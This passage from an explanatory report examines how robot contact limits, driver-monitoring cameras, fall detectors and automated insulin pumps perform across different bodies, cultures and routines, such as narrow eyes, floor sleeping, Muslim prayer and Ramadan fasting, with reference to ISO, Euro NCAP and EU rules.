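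A limit set at a low percentile could allow for a moderate difference between countries. If a company chose the 10th percentile of the Korean men, the robot would move at 0.20 metres per second, and in a population whose thresholds were 20% lower, many people would still feel nothing worse than pressure. The third quartile does not allow for such a difference, since most of the people measured already felt pain at that limit. But a low percentile makes the robot very slow, and a household that waits four times as long for its laundry may reasonably prefer an occasional bump that hurts a little and does no damage.

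Culture might still affect when people say that something hurts. A participant who thinks enduring discomfort is polite may press the button late, and words for mild pain do not match exactly between languages. A fair test would compare several countries using the same device, the same method of processing the pressure readings, carefully translated instructions, and the same mix of ages and sexes. Until someone runs one, designers have better reasons to consider who lives in a home than which country it is in.

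### What the newer standards kept

*ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (The Robot Report, February 2025) announced a new edition of ISO's main standard for industrial robots. ISO 10218:2025 includes the safety requirements for collaborative applications that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (Vincent and Dossogne, 2021) describes how, by 2021, a draft of this edition also set out how to measure the force and pressure of a contact.

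The announcement does not list the limits, so it is unclear from it whether ISO kept the Mainz pressures. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the revision was meant to include verified limits in Part 2 of the standard. The Magdeburg team had offered a full set. For transient contact, they swung a weighted pendulum at each volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop", rather than simply doubling the quasi-static values. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. The resulting pressure limit for the lower back is 180 newtons per square centimetre, which would allow the robot in the example to move at 0.34 metres per second, less than half the speed allowed under the 2016 figures.

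For service robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the first edition of ISO 13482, suggested that future editions might include "more complete numeric data for different categories of people", such as children, elderly persons and pregnant women. ISO's 2024 draft of the second edition omits that sentence from its introduction. A footnote in the draft requires anyone who uses certain quantitative data to consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. But ISO attaches the footnote to two other standards, on where to place safeguards and on ergonomic design, and not to pain limits, where the same check would be just as useful.

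Contact limits would be hard to set for children, because the researchers in Mainz, Magdeburg and South Korea tested only people of working age. An ethics committee would have good reason to hesitate before approving the same tests on young children, since they involve pressing a plunger into the body until it hurts. A designer might instead put a child's smaller mass into the formula for permitted speed. If the effective mass of the back fell from 40 kilograms to 10 and the force limit stayed the same, the permitted speed would rise from 0.79 to 1.0 metres per second. The physics is right, since a lighter body recoils more easily, which lowers the peak force. But the calculation doesn't account for whether a child can bear the same force as an adult, which nobody measured, or whether the child falls over.

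### Heads near the floor

The limits also rest on an assumption about posture, that people's heads stay out of the robot's reach. DGUV's guidance, which excludes household robots, tells companies to lay out a collaborative workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For the skull, forehead and face, the table gives no higher limit for transient contact. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery*, on contact with moving machine parts in general, covers the body only up to the shoulders.

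In a factory, a company can often meet this condition by keeping the arm low, because the workers are adults on their feet. In a home, a low arm may be level with a toddler's face or the head of somebody napping on the floor. If the arm comes down on the back of the person napping, the floor holds them in place, which makes the contact quasi-static and lowers the permitted force from 420 newtons to 210. The reduction is the same for Koreans and Germans, but it will matter more often in homes where people rest on the floor.

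## Driver monitoring and eye shape

Many new cars have a camera that watches the driver's face and sounds an alarm if the driver seems sleepy or looks away from the road. The alarm depends on measuring how far the driver's eyes open, just as robot contact limits depend on measuring pain thresholds.

### From a picture of a face to a warning

The camera usually sits on the steering column, windscreen pillar or mirror, and uses infrared light so it can work at night. Software finds the face in each picture and places *landmarks*, which are points at the corners of the eyes and along the edges of the lids. The distance between the upper and lower lids is the eyelid opening. Software often divides this by the width of the eye, so that a driver who looks smaller to the camera after leaning back does not seem to be closing their eyes.

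PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure) is the share of time, often over a minute, that the eyes are mostly closed. Researchers usually count an eye as mostly closed when it is at least 80% closed, though some use 70%. Ordinary blinks add little to PERCLOS because they are short, but a drowsy driver's eyelids close slowly and stay closed longer.

To calculate how closed an eye is, the software needs to know how far it opens when the driver is alert. It can assume a typical figure for everybody or measure each driver at the start of a trip. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical driver's eyes open 9 millimetres. An eye that is 70% closed is then open 2.7 millimetres. The software counts any narrower opening as mostly closed, and it warns the driver when PERCLOS passes 15%.

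In one minute, an alert driver whose eyes open 6 millimetres might spend 3 seconds blinking and 12 seconds squinting into low sun. Squinting narrows the opening to 40% of normal, or 2.4 millimetres. The software counts all 15 seconds as eye closure, gets a PERCLOS of 25% and wrongly warns the driver. If it used the driver's own baseline, the threshold would be 1.8 millimetres and only the blinks would count, for a PERCLOS of 5%.

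The table adds three other drivers. Each spends 3 seconds blinking and 12 seconds with lowered lids. While the lids are lowered, a squinting driver's eyes are at 40% of the normal opening and a drowsy driver's are at 25%.

| Driver's normal opening and state | Opening with lids lowered | PERCLOS, fixed threshold | PERCLOS, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm, alert but squinting | 2.4 mm | 25% (false alarm) | 5% |
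| 9 mm, alert but squinting | 3.6 mm | 5% | 5% |
| 6 mm, drowsy | 1.5 mm | 25% | 25% |
| 12 mm, drowsy | 3.0 mm | 5% (missed) | 25% |

The fixed threshold also misses the drowsy driver with wide eyes, which is arguably the more dangerous mistake.

A stricter definition of closure would help the squinting driver only if the camera measured accurately. At 80% closed, the fixed threshold would be 1.8 millimetres, and a perfect measurement would not set off the alarm. But if each pixel covers 0.4 millimetres of the face, underestimating the eye opening by two pixels would set it off.

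Personal baselines can also fail if the software measures them when the driver is already tired. A driver whose eyes normally open 9 millimetres might start a trip with them open only 6. The software would then treat 6 millimetres as normal and warn too late.

### Small eyes and lost points

In July 2022, a Chinese car blogger who posts as DerekTLM complained on the social network Weibo that his XPeng car kept classifying him as asleep because his eyes are small. XPeng scores how people use its driver assistance, and he had lost four points in three deductions over June and July, according to the *Qianjiang Evening News* (2022). He asked whether people with small eyes were barred from using Navigation Guided Pilot, the company's most advanced assistance feature at the time. He later posted a photograph and said his eyes were not really small, but would not open wide.

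The penalty was mild. According to CnEVPost, XPeng owners start with 100 points, get them all back every 12 months, and have to retake a safety test only if they reach zero. DerekTLM lost four points in two months, and at that rate would have lost about 24 of the 100 in a year.

The deductions were for frequent and prolonged distraction, although he described the problem as being mistaken for a sleeping driver. Narrow eyes could plausibly cause either mistake. The software has to find the iris and pupil to tell where a driver is looking, and narrower eyes show less of both. It is therefore unclear whether XPeng had set a threshold too high for him, which would be a specification failure, or whether the rule would have warned only inattentive drivers but the software misread his eyes, which would be a robustness failure.

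According to Shine, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, replied about two hours after the complaint and passed it to a member of staff. The company said on Weibo that its assisted-driving team had received the request for improvement. None of the reports describes any change XPeng then made. Pandaily's *Autonomous Driving System Misjudges Small Eyes for Sleepy Eyes* adds that another Chinese carmaker, NIO, set up a research group on the problem.

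NIO was involved because a second blogger, Chang Yan, had complained about it and other carmakers. He said that General Motors' Super Cruise flagged him as overtired, that a NIO ET7 flagged him as both tired and distracted, and that a Voyah Free blew cold air at him in winter to keep him awake. Notebookcheck's *Small-eyed electric car drivers suffer safety score deductions* mentions one exception, his first Tesla, which checked for his hands on the steering wheel instead of using a camera. That method doesn't depend on eye shape, but it also cannot detect whether the driver's eyes are open.

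The problem persisted three years later. Huanqiu (2025) reported that a Mr Li got more than twenty fatigue alerts on a single trip in a Xiaomi SU7, while his sister got none in the same car. The alarm stopped briefly, then started again when he let his eyes return to normal, which is decent informal evidence that eyelid opening was the cause. Other people said their Lynk & Co and Deepal cars did the same.

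MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued* reports that Xiaomi's customer service called the alerts "a very normal response from the system" and told owners they could switch the feature off, but advised against it. If the alerts were normal, the car was working as specified and the specification was wrong for Mr Li. Switching the feature off would stop the false alerts, but it would also leave him without a warning if he did fall asleep while driving.

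### Chinese cars that misread Chinese drivers

In Yicai Global's *Driver Monitoring Systems Need to Be Optimized to Detect Small Eyes*, Chang blamed foreign design. He argued that some of the cars came from Europe and the United States, so their algorithms were based mainly on the faces and builds of people there. An engineer at a carmaker told Yicai that the software was probably failing to recognise other types of face.

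Chang's explanation might account for Super Cruise, but it fits XPeng, NIO, Voyah and Xiaomi less well, because they are Chinese companies whose engineers see Chinese faces every day. It could still be partly right if these companies bought software developed on European faces, but nobody has reported where XPeng's software came from. Even then, it would not explain why Mr Li's sister had no trouble.

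Ordinary variation in how wide eyes open explains more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that alert drivers' eye openings are normally distributed with an average of 9 millimetres in one country and 10 in another, and a standard deviation of 1 millimetre in both. A system that fails below 7 millimetres would fail for 2.3% of drivers in the first country and 0.13% in the second, about 17 times as many. A small difference in averages can make a failure much more common in one country, which is what Chang noticed. But the system would still work for nearly 98% of drivers in the first country, so a small local trial could easily miss the problem, like the pilot of floor robots in 20 homes.

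Chinese makers also had little experience with driver monitoring. According to Yicai, only 543,300 newly insured cars in China had it in 2021, about 2.7% of the total. Many people with narrow eyes may have first encountered such a camera in the following year or two.

### Euro NCAP's list of drivers

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars sold in Europe, tells carmakers which drivers a monitoring system must work for. The list comes from a scheme that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, developed with the car industry. Grover and Avery wrote in *Development of a Direct Driver Status Monitoring Assessment Scheme* (2023) that a camera's effectiveness depends on how well it copes with drivers' personal characteristics, and gave facial and eye shape as their first example.

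Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) has the current ranges.

| Characteristic | Range | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 | Must work |
| Sex | Male and female | Must work |
| Stature | 5th-percentile woman to 95th-percentile man | Must work |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick types 1 to 6, from very light to very dark | Must work |
| Eyelid opening | 6.0 to 12.0 mm | Must work |
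| Glasses | Lenses that pass more than 70% of the camera's light, including thick rims | Must work |
| Dark sunglasses | Lenses that pass less than 15% of that light | Must tell the driver if it does not work |
| Facial hair | Shorter than 20 mm, and longer than 150 mm | Must work |
| Face mask | Covering the nose and mouth | Must work |
| Hat, fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash makeup | – | Must tell the driver if it does not work |

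Euro NCAP measures the eyelid opening halfway between the corners of the eye, while the driver is awake and attentive. The range ran from 6 to 14 millimetres in Grover and Avery's version, and the lower end, which matters to DerekTLM and Mr Li, is still 6. Other items have become stricter. A system used to be allowed to stop working for a driver with a face mask or a long beard, as long as it signalled that it had.

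A maker can legally ignore these requirements and sell the car with a worse rating. But driver monitoring is worth 25 points, and a maker must cover every range in full to earn any of them. The camera must also detect short closures, because the protocol counts closed eyes as a microsleep after one to two seconds and as sleep after three. Drivers must not be able to adjust the sensitivity, and the system must turn back on at the start of every journey, so someone like Mr Li would have to switch it off each time he drove.

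### How a maker shows that it works

Most of the evidence comes from the maker. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) asks the maker for a file of test results at least two months before any laboratory tests. It suggests including at least one person with an eyelid opening of 6 to 8 millimetres, one with 8 to 10 and one above 10. If the only person in the narrowest group has an opening of 7.9 millimetres, the file would contain no evidence about openings of 6 millimetres.

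The guidance also suggests that systems detect at least 40% of drowsy drivers and give no more than one false drowsiness or impairment alert every two hours. Neither figure is a pass mark, and the false alert rate is an average over all the hours driven. If a driver with narrow eyes did 5% of the test driving and got eight false alerts an hour, while everyone else got one every ten hours, the average would still be just under one every two hours.

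Laboratories then check parts of the file. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver whose features fall within the listed ranges shuts their eyes for up to 4 seconds to imitate a microsleep and up to 7 to imitate sleep. This tests whether the car notices closed eyes, which was not Mr Li's problem. A drive on public roads is more relevant to his case, because the test driver notes any drowsiness alerts they get while feeling alert, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if the problem is serious. But a driver whose eyes open 9 millimetres is unlikely to get these false alerts.

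### What EU law requires

EU law requires a drowsiness warning and a distraction warning, and neither rule mentions eyelid opening. Under the drowsiness rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the car must look mainly for signs in the driving, such as fewer small steering corrections or more wandering within the lane. Eye measurements can only supplement these. The car must warn a driver who reaches level 8 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

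The maker tests the system on at least ten people who match the vehicle's "targeted demography". One way to pass is to detect more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average. The maker must also design the system to minimise errors, but the pass criteria set no limit on false alarms. Makers may use PERCLOS instead of the sleepiness scale to decide which participants were drowsy, if they can show the two are equivalent. This could hide the problem with narrow eyes, because if a fixed threshold wrongly marked an alert participant as drowsy, a false alarm from the car would count as a correct detection.

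The distraction warning became compulsory for new types of vehicle in 2024 and for all new vehicles in 2026, according to the Council of the European Union (2023). Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), the car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 or more. Authorities need only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or beard. The rules specify where that driver's eyes should be in the car, but not how far they should open.

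The maker also has to show that the system works for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union", but only within limitations that the maker describes. These may concern the driver, so they could include narrow eyes. Both EU rules also forbid the system from identifying people by their faces, so it cannot use the camera to recognise a regular driver and retrieve their baseline. It would have to relearn the baseline on each trip or get it another way, such as from a driver profile.

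In March 2026, the United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted its own rules on both warnings. UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) says the proposed distraction rule was based on the EU's. Because countries outside Europe also use UN vehicle rules, "representative" could come to mean different drivers in different places. The Standardization Administration of China's *Performance requirements and test methods for driver attention monitoring system* (2022), a voluntary standard, refers to China's own tables of adult body dimensions. It also sets requirements for accuracy, defined as the share of detections that are correct, so a system with many false alarms would score badly.

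### What a list gains and what it misses

A list names some of the cases that a general duty to foresee misuse leaves each designer to think of. An engineer who has never thought about eyelids will still find "6.0 mm" in the protocol and have to look for drivers with narrow eyes, whom a random sample could easily leave out. Because the list treats eyelid opening as a measurement of one person, nobody has to decide what an Asian eye looks like, and the list covers Mr Li and a Norwegian with drooping lids equally well.

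But like the vacuum cleaner standard, the list covers only what someone thought to include. A driver whose eyes open 5.5 millimetres falls outside the protocol's limits and gets no assurance from it, although that driver probably needs it most. Laughing narrows many people's eyes, but makers only have to describe how it affects the system.

The list also treats each characteristic separately, although drivers combine them. The dossier guidance divides drivers into three groups by stature, two by sex, and three each by age, skin and eyelid opening, which makes 162 combinations without counting glasses. For the false-alarm tests, it suggests one person in each group, so three people chosen to fit could cover every group. A short driver with narrow eyes and thick-rimmed glasses, filmed from an unusual angle, might have a combination that nobody tested.

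## Fall alarms and insulin pumps under different daily routines

Daily routines can change suddenly. During Ramadan, many people who normally eat lunch eat and drink nothing until sunset. Many Muslims also put their foreheads to the floor in prayer every day of the year. Fall detectors and automated insulin pumps have to work in homes with these routines. The small amount of published evidence suggests that insulin pumps work well during Ramadan fasting, but there is hardly any evidence on how prayer affects fall detectors.

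### What counts as a fall

Some fall detectors are worn on the belt or wrist, and others monitor a room with a camera or radar. *How Accurately Can Your Wrist Device Recognize Daily Activities and Detect Falls?* describes a wrist device that looks for the acceleration pattern of a fall and then checks whether the wearer is hardly moving. The second step assumes that anyone who can still move can also call for help. The camera system in *Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) identifies a fall from how fast the person's height drops, how wide the body looks compared with its height, and which way the body points.

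*Advanced Millimeter-Wave Radar System for Real-Time Multiple-Human Tracking and Fall Detection* (Shen, Nunez-Yanez and Dahnoun, 2024) describes a simpler rule. The software compares the height and shape of a person's radar reflections with three templates, in which the centre of the body is about 1 metre above the floor for someone walking, 0.6 metres for someone sitting and 0.2 metres for someone lying on the ground. Height counts for 70% of the match and shape for 30%, and the software ignores the speed of the descent. It picks the most common status over the last 20 frames, about one second, and can email an alert if that status is a fall.

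In tests with 15 people aged 20 to 35, the system recognised 99% of falls. But its fall category covers anyone "lying or sitting on the ground", which includes a person eating dinner on a floor cushion. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the system has trouble distinguishing a fall from deliberately lying down on a mattress, and suggest that the speed of the descent might help.

A fall alarm must bring help to a person who has fallen and cannot get up. The radar cannot detect that condition directly, so its designers made it detect a body close to the floor instead, much as van Lamsweerde's engineer substituted engine speed for a driver's intention. This works in homes where people use chairs and raised beds. It is a specification failure in a home with floor bedding, because even a radar that detected bodies close to the floor perfectly would report a fall every night.

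Milesight's *Factors Affecting Accuracy* gives a similar warning about the company's commercial radar. It lists people lying on the floor among the things that may trigger a false alarm, along with pets, low oscillating fans and robot vacuums. A family that sleeps on the floor can act on this warning only by replacing the detector or switching to beds.

### Who performed the falls

Engineers usually develop fall-detection rules on recordings of volunteers who fall on purpose and perform everyday activities. *The Methods of Fall Detection*, a literature review, names tFall, UMAFall, UP-Fall, MobiFall and DLR as the most prominent collections.

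Most of the volunteers in these fall-detection datasets were young. Martínez-Villaseñor, Ponce and colleagues (2019) recorded 17 healthy people at a Mexican university for *UP-Fall Detection Dataset*. *An Approach for Fall Prediction Based on Kinematics of Body Key Points* gives their ages as 18 to 24 and explains that asking older adults to fall would be too dangerous. For *UMAFall*, Casilari and Santoyo-Ramón (2016) had 19 people in Málaga act out a set list of activities and falls. The newer *SAFER-Activities* (2026) has 46 performers, but the oldest was 58. *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (2026) still tested its method on small datasets, one with five people falling and another with four.

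Sucerquia, López and Vargas-Bonilla (2017) recorded older people as well in *SisFall*, and describe three of the earlier collections. The table adds AybuFall, from *Elderly Fall Detection and Prayer Movement Dataset* (2026), by a university in Ankara.

| Data set | Performers | Everyday activities | Types of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobiFall | 24 people aged 22–42 | 9 | 4 |
| tFall | 10 people aged 20–42 | One week of ordinary life, unlabelled | 8 |
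| DLR | 16 people aged 23–50 | 6 | Not specified |
| SisFall | 23 people aged 19–30 and 15 aged 60–75 | 19 | 15 |
| UP-Fall | 17 people aged 18–24 | 11 activities and falls in total | |
| UMAFall | 19 people | A set list | A set list |
| SAFER-Activities | 46 people aged 18–58 | 30 classes, including falls | |
| AybuFall | 17 people aged 23–43 | 13, plus 5 prayer movements | 11 |

The SisFall dataset shows that even a carefully planned list of activities can leave out those done on the floor. Sucerquia and colleagues asked 15 older people and 17 retirement homes in Colombia how falls happen. They chose everyday activities that were common, that resembled falls in their acceleration, or that involved high acceleration. Their volunteers sat down on half-height and low chairs, got into a car, bent at the knees, and lay down from a sitting position. The 19 activities don't include sitting on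 the floor, kneeling or praying. The list may describe daily life in Medellín well, but engineers in other countries also use it.

Researchers also borrow lists of test movements from each other. For *An Analysis on Sensor Locations of the Human Body*, 14 young people performed 20 falls and 16 everyday activities taken from an earlier trial. Borrowing makes results easier to compare, but it also repeats the first list's omissions. *Online Fall Detection Using Wrist Devices* criticises several of the main collections for not explaining why they include the movements they do.

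The tFall volunteers carried phones through a week of ordinary life, so their recordings would include any floor sitting or prayer they did. Nobody labelled the activities, so an engineer couldn't use the recordings to find out which activities cause false alarms.

### False alarms on the floor

When researchers do test floor activities, these cause most of the false alarms. In the 2016 camera study, 62.5% of false alarms came from lying down, 25% from sitting on the floor and 12.5% from everything else. These percentages are rough, since they would fit a total of only eight alarms. Unusually, the study also states its assumption about normal behaviour. It plays down the false alarms from lying on the floor because this activity "cannot be thought as 'normal'".

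*Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* combined a camera with force sensors in the floor. Eight people performed five everyday activities twice each, and the system raised two false alarms in 80 trials. Both came from the 16 trials of deliberately lying down, when two participants dropped to the floor quickly and hard. The false alarm rate was 2.5% overall but 12.5% for lying down, so the overall rate would be higher in a household where people often lie down on the floor.

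Making a fall detector less sensitive can reduce false alarms, but it may then miss falls. Sucerquia and colleagues measured this trade-off with several simple rules for a sensor worn at the waist. Their most accurate rule detected 95.5% of young people's falls and raised no alarm in 96.4% of their everyday activities, a measure called specificity. With the same threshold, it detected only 85.3% of the falls by a 60-year-old judo expert, the only older person the ethics committee allowed to fall. When the researchers lowered the thresholds until the rules missed almost no falls, specificity dropped to between 33% and 68%.

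Fall detectors can also raise false alarms more often in daily use than in testing. The detector in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* raised none in nearly 29 hours with five young adults. With nine residents of a care home, it raised ten in 214 hours, during which there was one real fall. The number per resident ranged from none for three of them to several for two others, although all nine lived in the same building.

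### Five prayers a day

In each cycle of Muslim prayer, the worshipper stands, bows, goes down to the floor, touches it with the forehead, sits back and touches it again. The five daily prayers contain 17 cycles, so someone who prays all five goes down to the floor 17 times a day, or about 6,200 times a year. Voluntary prayers add more.

The three kinds of detector would probably respond differently to prostration during prayer. The wrist device should raise few alarms, because worshippers usually go down under control and start moving again within seconds. A camera that detects a fast drop in height might also raise few. But the Bristol radar rule ignores speed and needs only about a second. During prostration, the middle of a worshipper's body is perhaps 30 centimetres above the floor, which is closer to the template for lying than the one for sitting. If the software counted every prostration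 as a new fall, it could send a relative 34 emails a day. A commercial detector would probably wait longer before alerting anyone.

These are predictions from the rules, and there seems to be no published test of how often a marketed fall detector raises false alarms during prayer. Some researchers have worked on the problem, mostly in countries with many Muslims. *Fall detection based on accelerometer and gyroscope using back propagation*, from an Indonesian university, includes squatting and praying among the movements its detector should recognise. *Enhancing Elderly Care with Wearable Technology* (Jarrah, Toubal and Bengherbia, 2024) presents a data set of falls and everyday activities during Muslim prayer. AybuFall's sensors were on the right arm and forehead, so its recordings may not transfer well to a detector worn on the belt.

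The gap also affects lower-body implants. Manufacturers design and test them using data on how people walk, so Mihcin, Sahin and colleagues (2023) recorded prayer movements and different styles of sitting for *Database covering the prayer movements which were not available previously*.

Even a small error rate would matter over 6,205 descents. Suppose an older person falls once a year, the average Sucerquia and colleagues give for older people living independently, and a detector catches 95% of falls. The table shows the expected results at different rates of false alarm per descent, ignoring false alarms from other activities. The first rate is that of the most accurate SisFall rule on young people's everyday activities, and the others are invented.

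| False alarms per descent | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real falls |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 223 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 62 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 60% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise a false alarm in no more than about 1 descent in 6,500. No test described here is large enough to confirm such a low rate. The camera and floor sensor system raised no false alarms in 16 kneeling trials, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

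As with the floor robots, individuals can differ widely from the average. For example, many older Muslims who find it hard to get down to the floor pray on a chair, so some of the people most likely to need a fall detector would rarely lower themselves to the floor in prayer.

Makers often report much lower error rates than those in the table, but it isn't always clear what the percentages count. *TaFall* (2026), which describes a heat-sensing detector, notes that a 2% rate can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. Its own rate in a long-term home test was 0.00126%. *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm* reports a specificity of 99.9985% for a worn sensor tested on older people in everyday life. If a detector makes a decision every second, a person who spends the day in an armchair adds tens of thousands of correct decisions, which improves the percentage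 even though the detector is no better at recognising prayer. More useful measures would be alarms per descent to the floor for a Muslim family and alarms per night for a family that sleeps on the floor.

### How an insulin pump corrects itself

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An ordinary pump delivers a slow background dose, called basal insulin, at rates the patient and doctor set in advance. An automated system adds a glucose sensor under the skin and software that keeps adjusting the dose.

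Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, describe the software in one widely sold system, the MiniMed 780G. It is based on a proportional–integral–derivative controller, which in textbook form calculates

dose rate = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

where e is the difference between measured glucose and the target, and the three K's are constants. The first term responds to how high glucose is now, the second to how long it has been off target, and the third to how fast it is changing. The user can set the target at 100, 110 or 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The system also gives extra correction doses by itself and tries to detect meals.

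The formula doesn't depend on the time of day, so moving lunch from noon to sunset doesn't make it wrong. But the system assumes that users will enter how much carbohydrate they are about to eat, which they still have to do because insulin from a pump acts more slowly than most food raises glucose. The loop can correct for a forgotten or badly estimated meal, but only after glucose has started to rise.

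The pump also cannot remove insulin or supply sugar. If glucose falls too low, it can stop delivery, but the insulin already in the body keeps working. The system therefore depends on the user to eat when necessary, which is an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense. A person who is fasting may be reluctant to eat.

Suppose a patient fasting for Ramadan normally gets 1 unit of basal insulin an hour but needs only 0.8 while fasting. Over a 14-hour fast, a pump at the usual fixed rate would deliver 2.8 units too many. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the excess would take the patient from 160 mg/dL in the morning to 48 by sunset, and doctors usually treat anything below 70 as low. An automated system would detect the fall and reduce the dose, even with no information about the fast.

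### Fasting with a pump

Islam exempts people from fasting if it would endanger their health, but many people with diabetes fast anyway. *Pre-Ramadan time-below-range stratifies the simulated pump basal-rate dose–response during Ramadan fasting* cites EPIDIAR, a survey in 13 countries, in which 42.8% of people with type 1 diabetes fasted for at least 15 days. Fewer than half of the patients on insulin adjusted their dose. Glucose can fall too low during the fast and then rise sharply after iftar, the sunset meal, which is often rich in carbohydrate.

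*The Use of MiniMed780G System Is Associated With Stable Glycemic Control* followed 43 people with type 1 diabetes before, during and after Ramadan. They used the same automated system throughout, and their glucose control stayed stable. One of the main measures was time in range, the percentage of time glucose stays within target limits, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL. The result is encouraging because the fast changes eating, sleep and exercise at the same time.

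The study was observational and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same people would have done worse with an ordinary pump and equally good advice. Its conclusion recommends studies with comparison groups and more varied patients.

A stable daily average can also hide changes within the day. Suppose someone's glucose is in range 70% of the time before Ramadan. If that rises to 85% during a 14-hour fast and falls to 49% over the other 10 hours, the daily figure is still 70%. Separate results for fasting hours, the hours after iftar and episodes of low glucose give a better measure of how well a pump works.

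Selection probably explains part of the good result. The 43 users were 30 years old on average and had had diabetes for an average of 14 years, so they were experienced with insulin. Their average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous two or three months, was 7.2%, close to the 7% that doctors commonly recommend for adults. None had cardiovascular disease, though five had kidney disease caused by diabetes. They also had access to an expensive pump and the clinic that supports it. Many people in the EPIDIAR survey would have been less well prepared. *Potential benefits of hybrid closed‐loop systems for managing moderate‐ to high‐risk individuals* (Alguwaihes, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) addresses people whose diabetes makes fasting riskier, for whom the question is more urgent.

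Medical advice is another likely reason. International guidelines recommend assessing each patient's risk before Ramadan, teaching them how to fast safely, monitoring glucose continuously, adjusting insulin for each patient and agreeing when to break the fast. A patient might raise the pump's target from 100 to 120 mg/dL to guard against low glucose, or eat a smaller iftar. If patients in a study do these things, their results reflect the advice as well as the algorithm. A controlled trial would have to give both groups the same advice and record every change of settings.

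The right adjustment also differs between patients. Researchers can compare adjustments on simulated patients without hurting anybody.

The study that cites EPIDIAR compared five dosing policies on the same virtual patients and found that the effect of changing the basal rate depended on how much time a patient had spent with low glucose before Ramadan. Basing Ramadan settings on each patient's own record would therefore be better than using the same settings for all Muslim patients.

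### Feedback and fixed patterns

The pump results fit the idea that a system works better under a new routine if it measures the outcome and corrects itself. When fasting reduces the need for insulin, glucose falls and the pump delivers less. A fall detector's readings, however, don't show when it has mistaken prayer for a fall, so it can repeat the mistake at the next prayer.

This is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. The pump users had chosen a demanding treatment and had medical support, while a family may install a fall detector with only a manual. Doctors also know the dates of Ramadan in advance and can prepare for it. A fairer comparison would give fall detector users similar help, such as a visit from someone who asks where they sleep and pray and adjusts the detector.

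A detector can also learn from its user. *SiFall* (2023) describes one that uses radio signals and keeps updating its model of a person's normal activities. In a three-day test with one person, it raised nine false alarms on the first day, two on the second and one on the third, although the number of fall-like activities stayed about the same. Most of the first day's false alarms came from sitting on a sofa. The detector might learn to ignore sitting on floor cushions in the same way.

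However, a detector that learns to ignore people lying near the floor could miss someone who collapses there. After the three days, the detector missed a simulated fall in which the person rolled out of bed, although the updates may not have caused this. The risk is smaller for the pump because a glucose level of 48 mg/dL is dangerous whatever the person's routine, whereas someone lying on the floor may have broken a hip or may be taking a nap.

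One way to tell a fall from ordinary lying down or prayer is to ask the person. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that starts a 60-second safety check when it detects someone lying down, even on a sofa. If the person says "okay" or presses a button, the robot ends the check and leaves them alone until they get up. This comes closer to testing whether the person needs help, but the robot's developers have not yet tried it with everyday activities. It would also need to allow for people who are asleep and for worshippers, who do not normally interrupt prayer to answer questions.

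## Design studies that compare cultures, and a robot built on them

Designers can also ask people how they live before building anything. Since the 2000s, researchers have asked people in different countries what they want from a robot. A European and Japanese project called CARESSES gave a robot explicit knowledge about its users' cultures. But most of this research is about what people like, and people can like a robot that is dangerous in their home.

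### Ideal robots on paper

For *Cultural Design of Domestic Robots* (2012), Lee, Sung and colleagues asked 20 people in South Korea and 20 in the United States to make a picture of their ideal home robot, whether or not it was technically possible. The participants, who included a nurse, a restaurant owner and a professional cleaner, then explained their pictures in interviews. The researchers sorted more than 200 design ideas from each country by appearance, way of interacting, social role and task.

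The robots that Koreans pictured often resembled a family member. Eleven of the 20 Koreans wanted a tender, friendly and warm robot, and some compared theirs to a mother or a son. Their robots averaged 4.7 feet tall, slightly shorter than a Korean woman. Seventeen of the 20 Americans pictured a modern, functional robot whose size depended on its job. Some American robots were small enough to put away, while others were big enough to hold a dishwasher and a refrigerator.

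Nine Koreans but only one American wanted the robot to teach or look after children. Koreans accepted the robot as a friend for children but expected it simply to obey adults, and several drew it with a remote control or buttons on its body. Americans more often wanted a robot that worked by itself, and five wanted it to learn their habits. Lee, Sung and colleagues link these differences to the meaning of home, which they describe as a place for the family to rest in Korea and a form of self-expression in the West.

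If the two groups had the same preferences, a gap as large as nine to one would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such studies. The evidence for some of the other gaps is weaker. Four Americans and no Koreans wanted help with gardening, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten. The Americans also cut pictures out of technology and family magazines while the Koreans drew, and Lee, Sung and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the groups different ideas. It might explain some of the metal and circuit boards, but probably not the difference over childcare.

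The gardening result probably reflects housing more than taste, because Koreans who live in apartments have no garden. Korean participants also had less use for a robot that guards the house, since most Koreans live in apartment buildings with security guards. The drawings therefore revealed some facts about homes that the researchers had not set out to collect.

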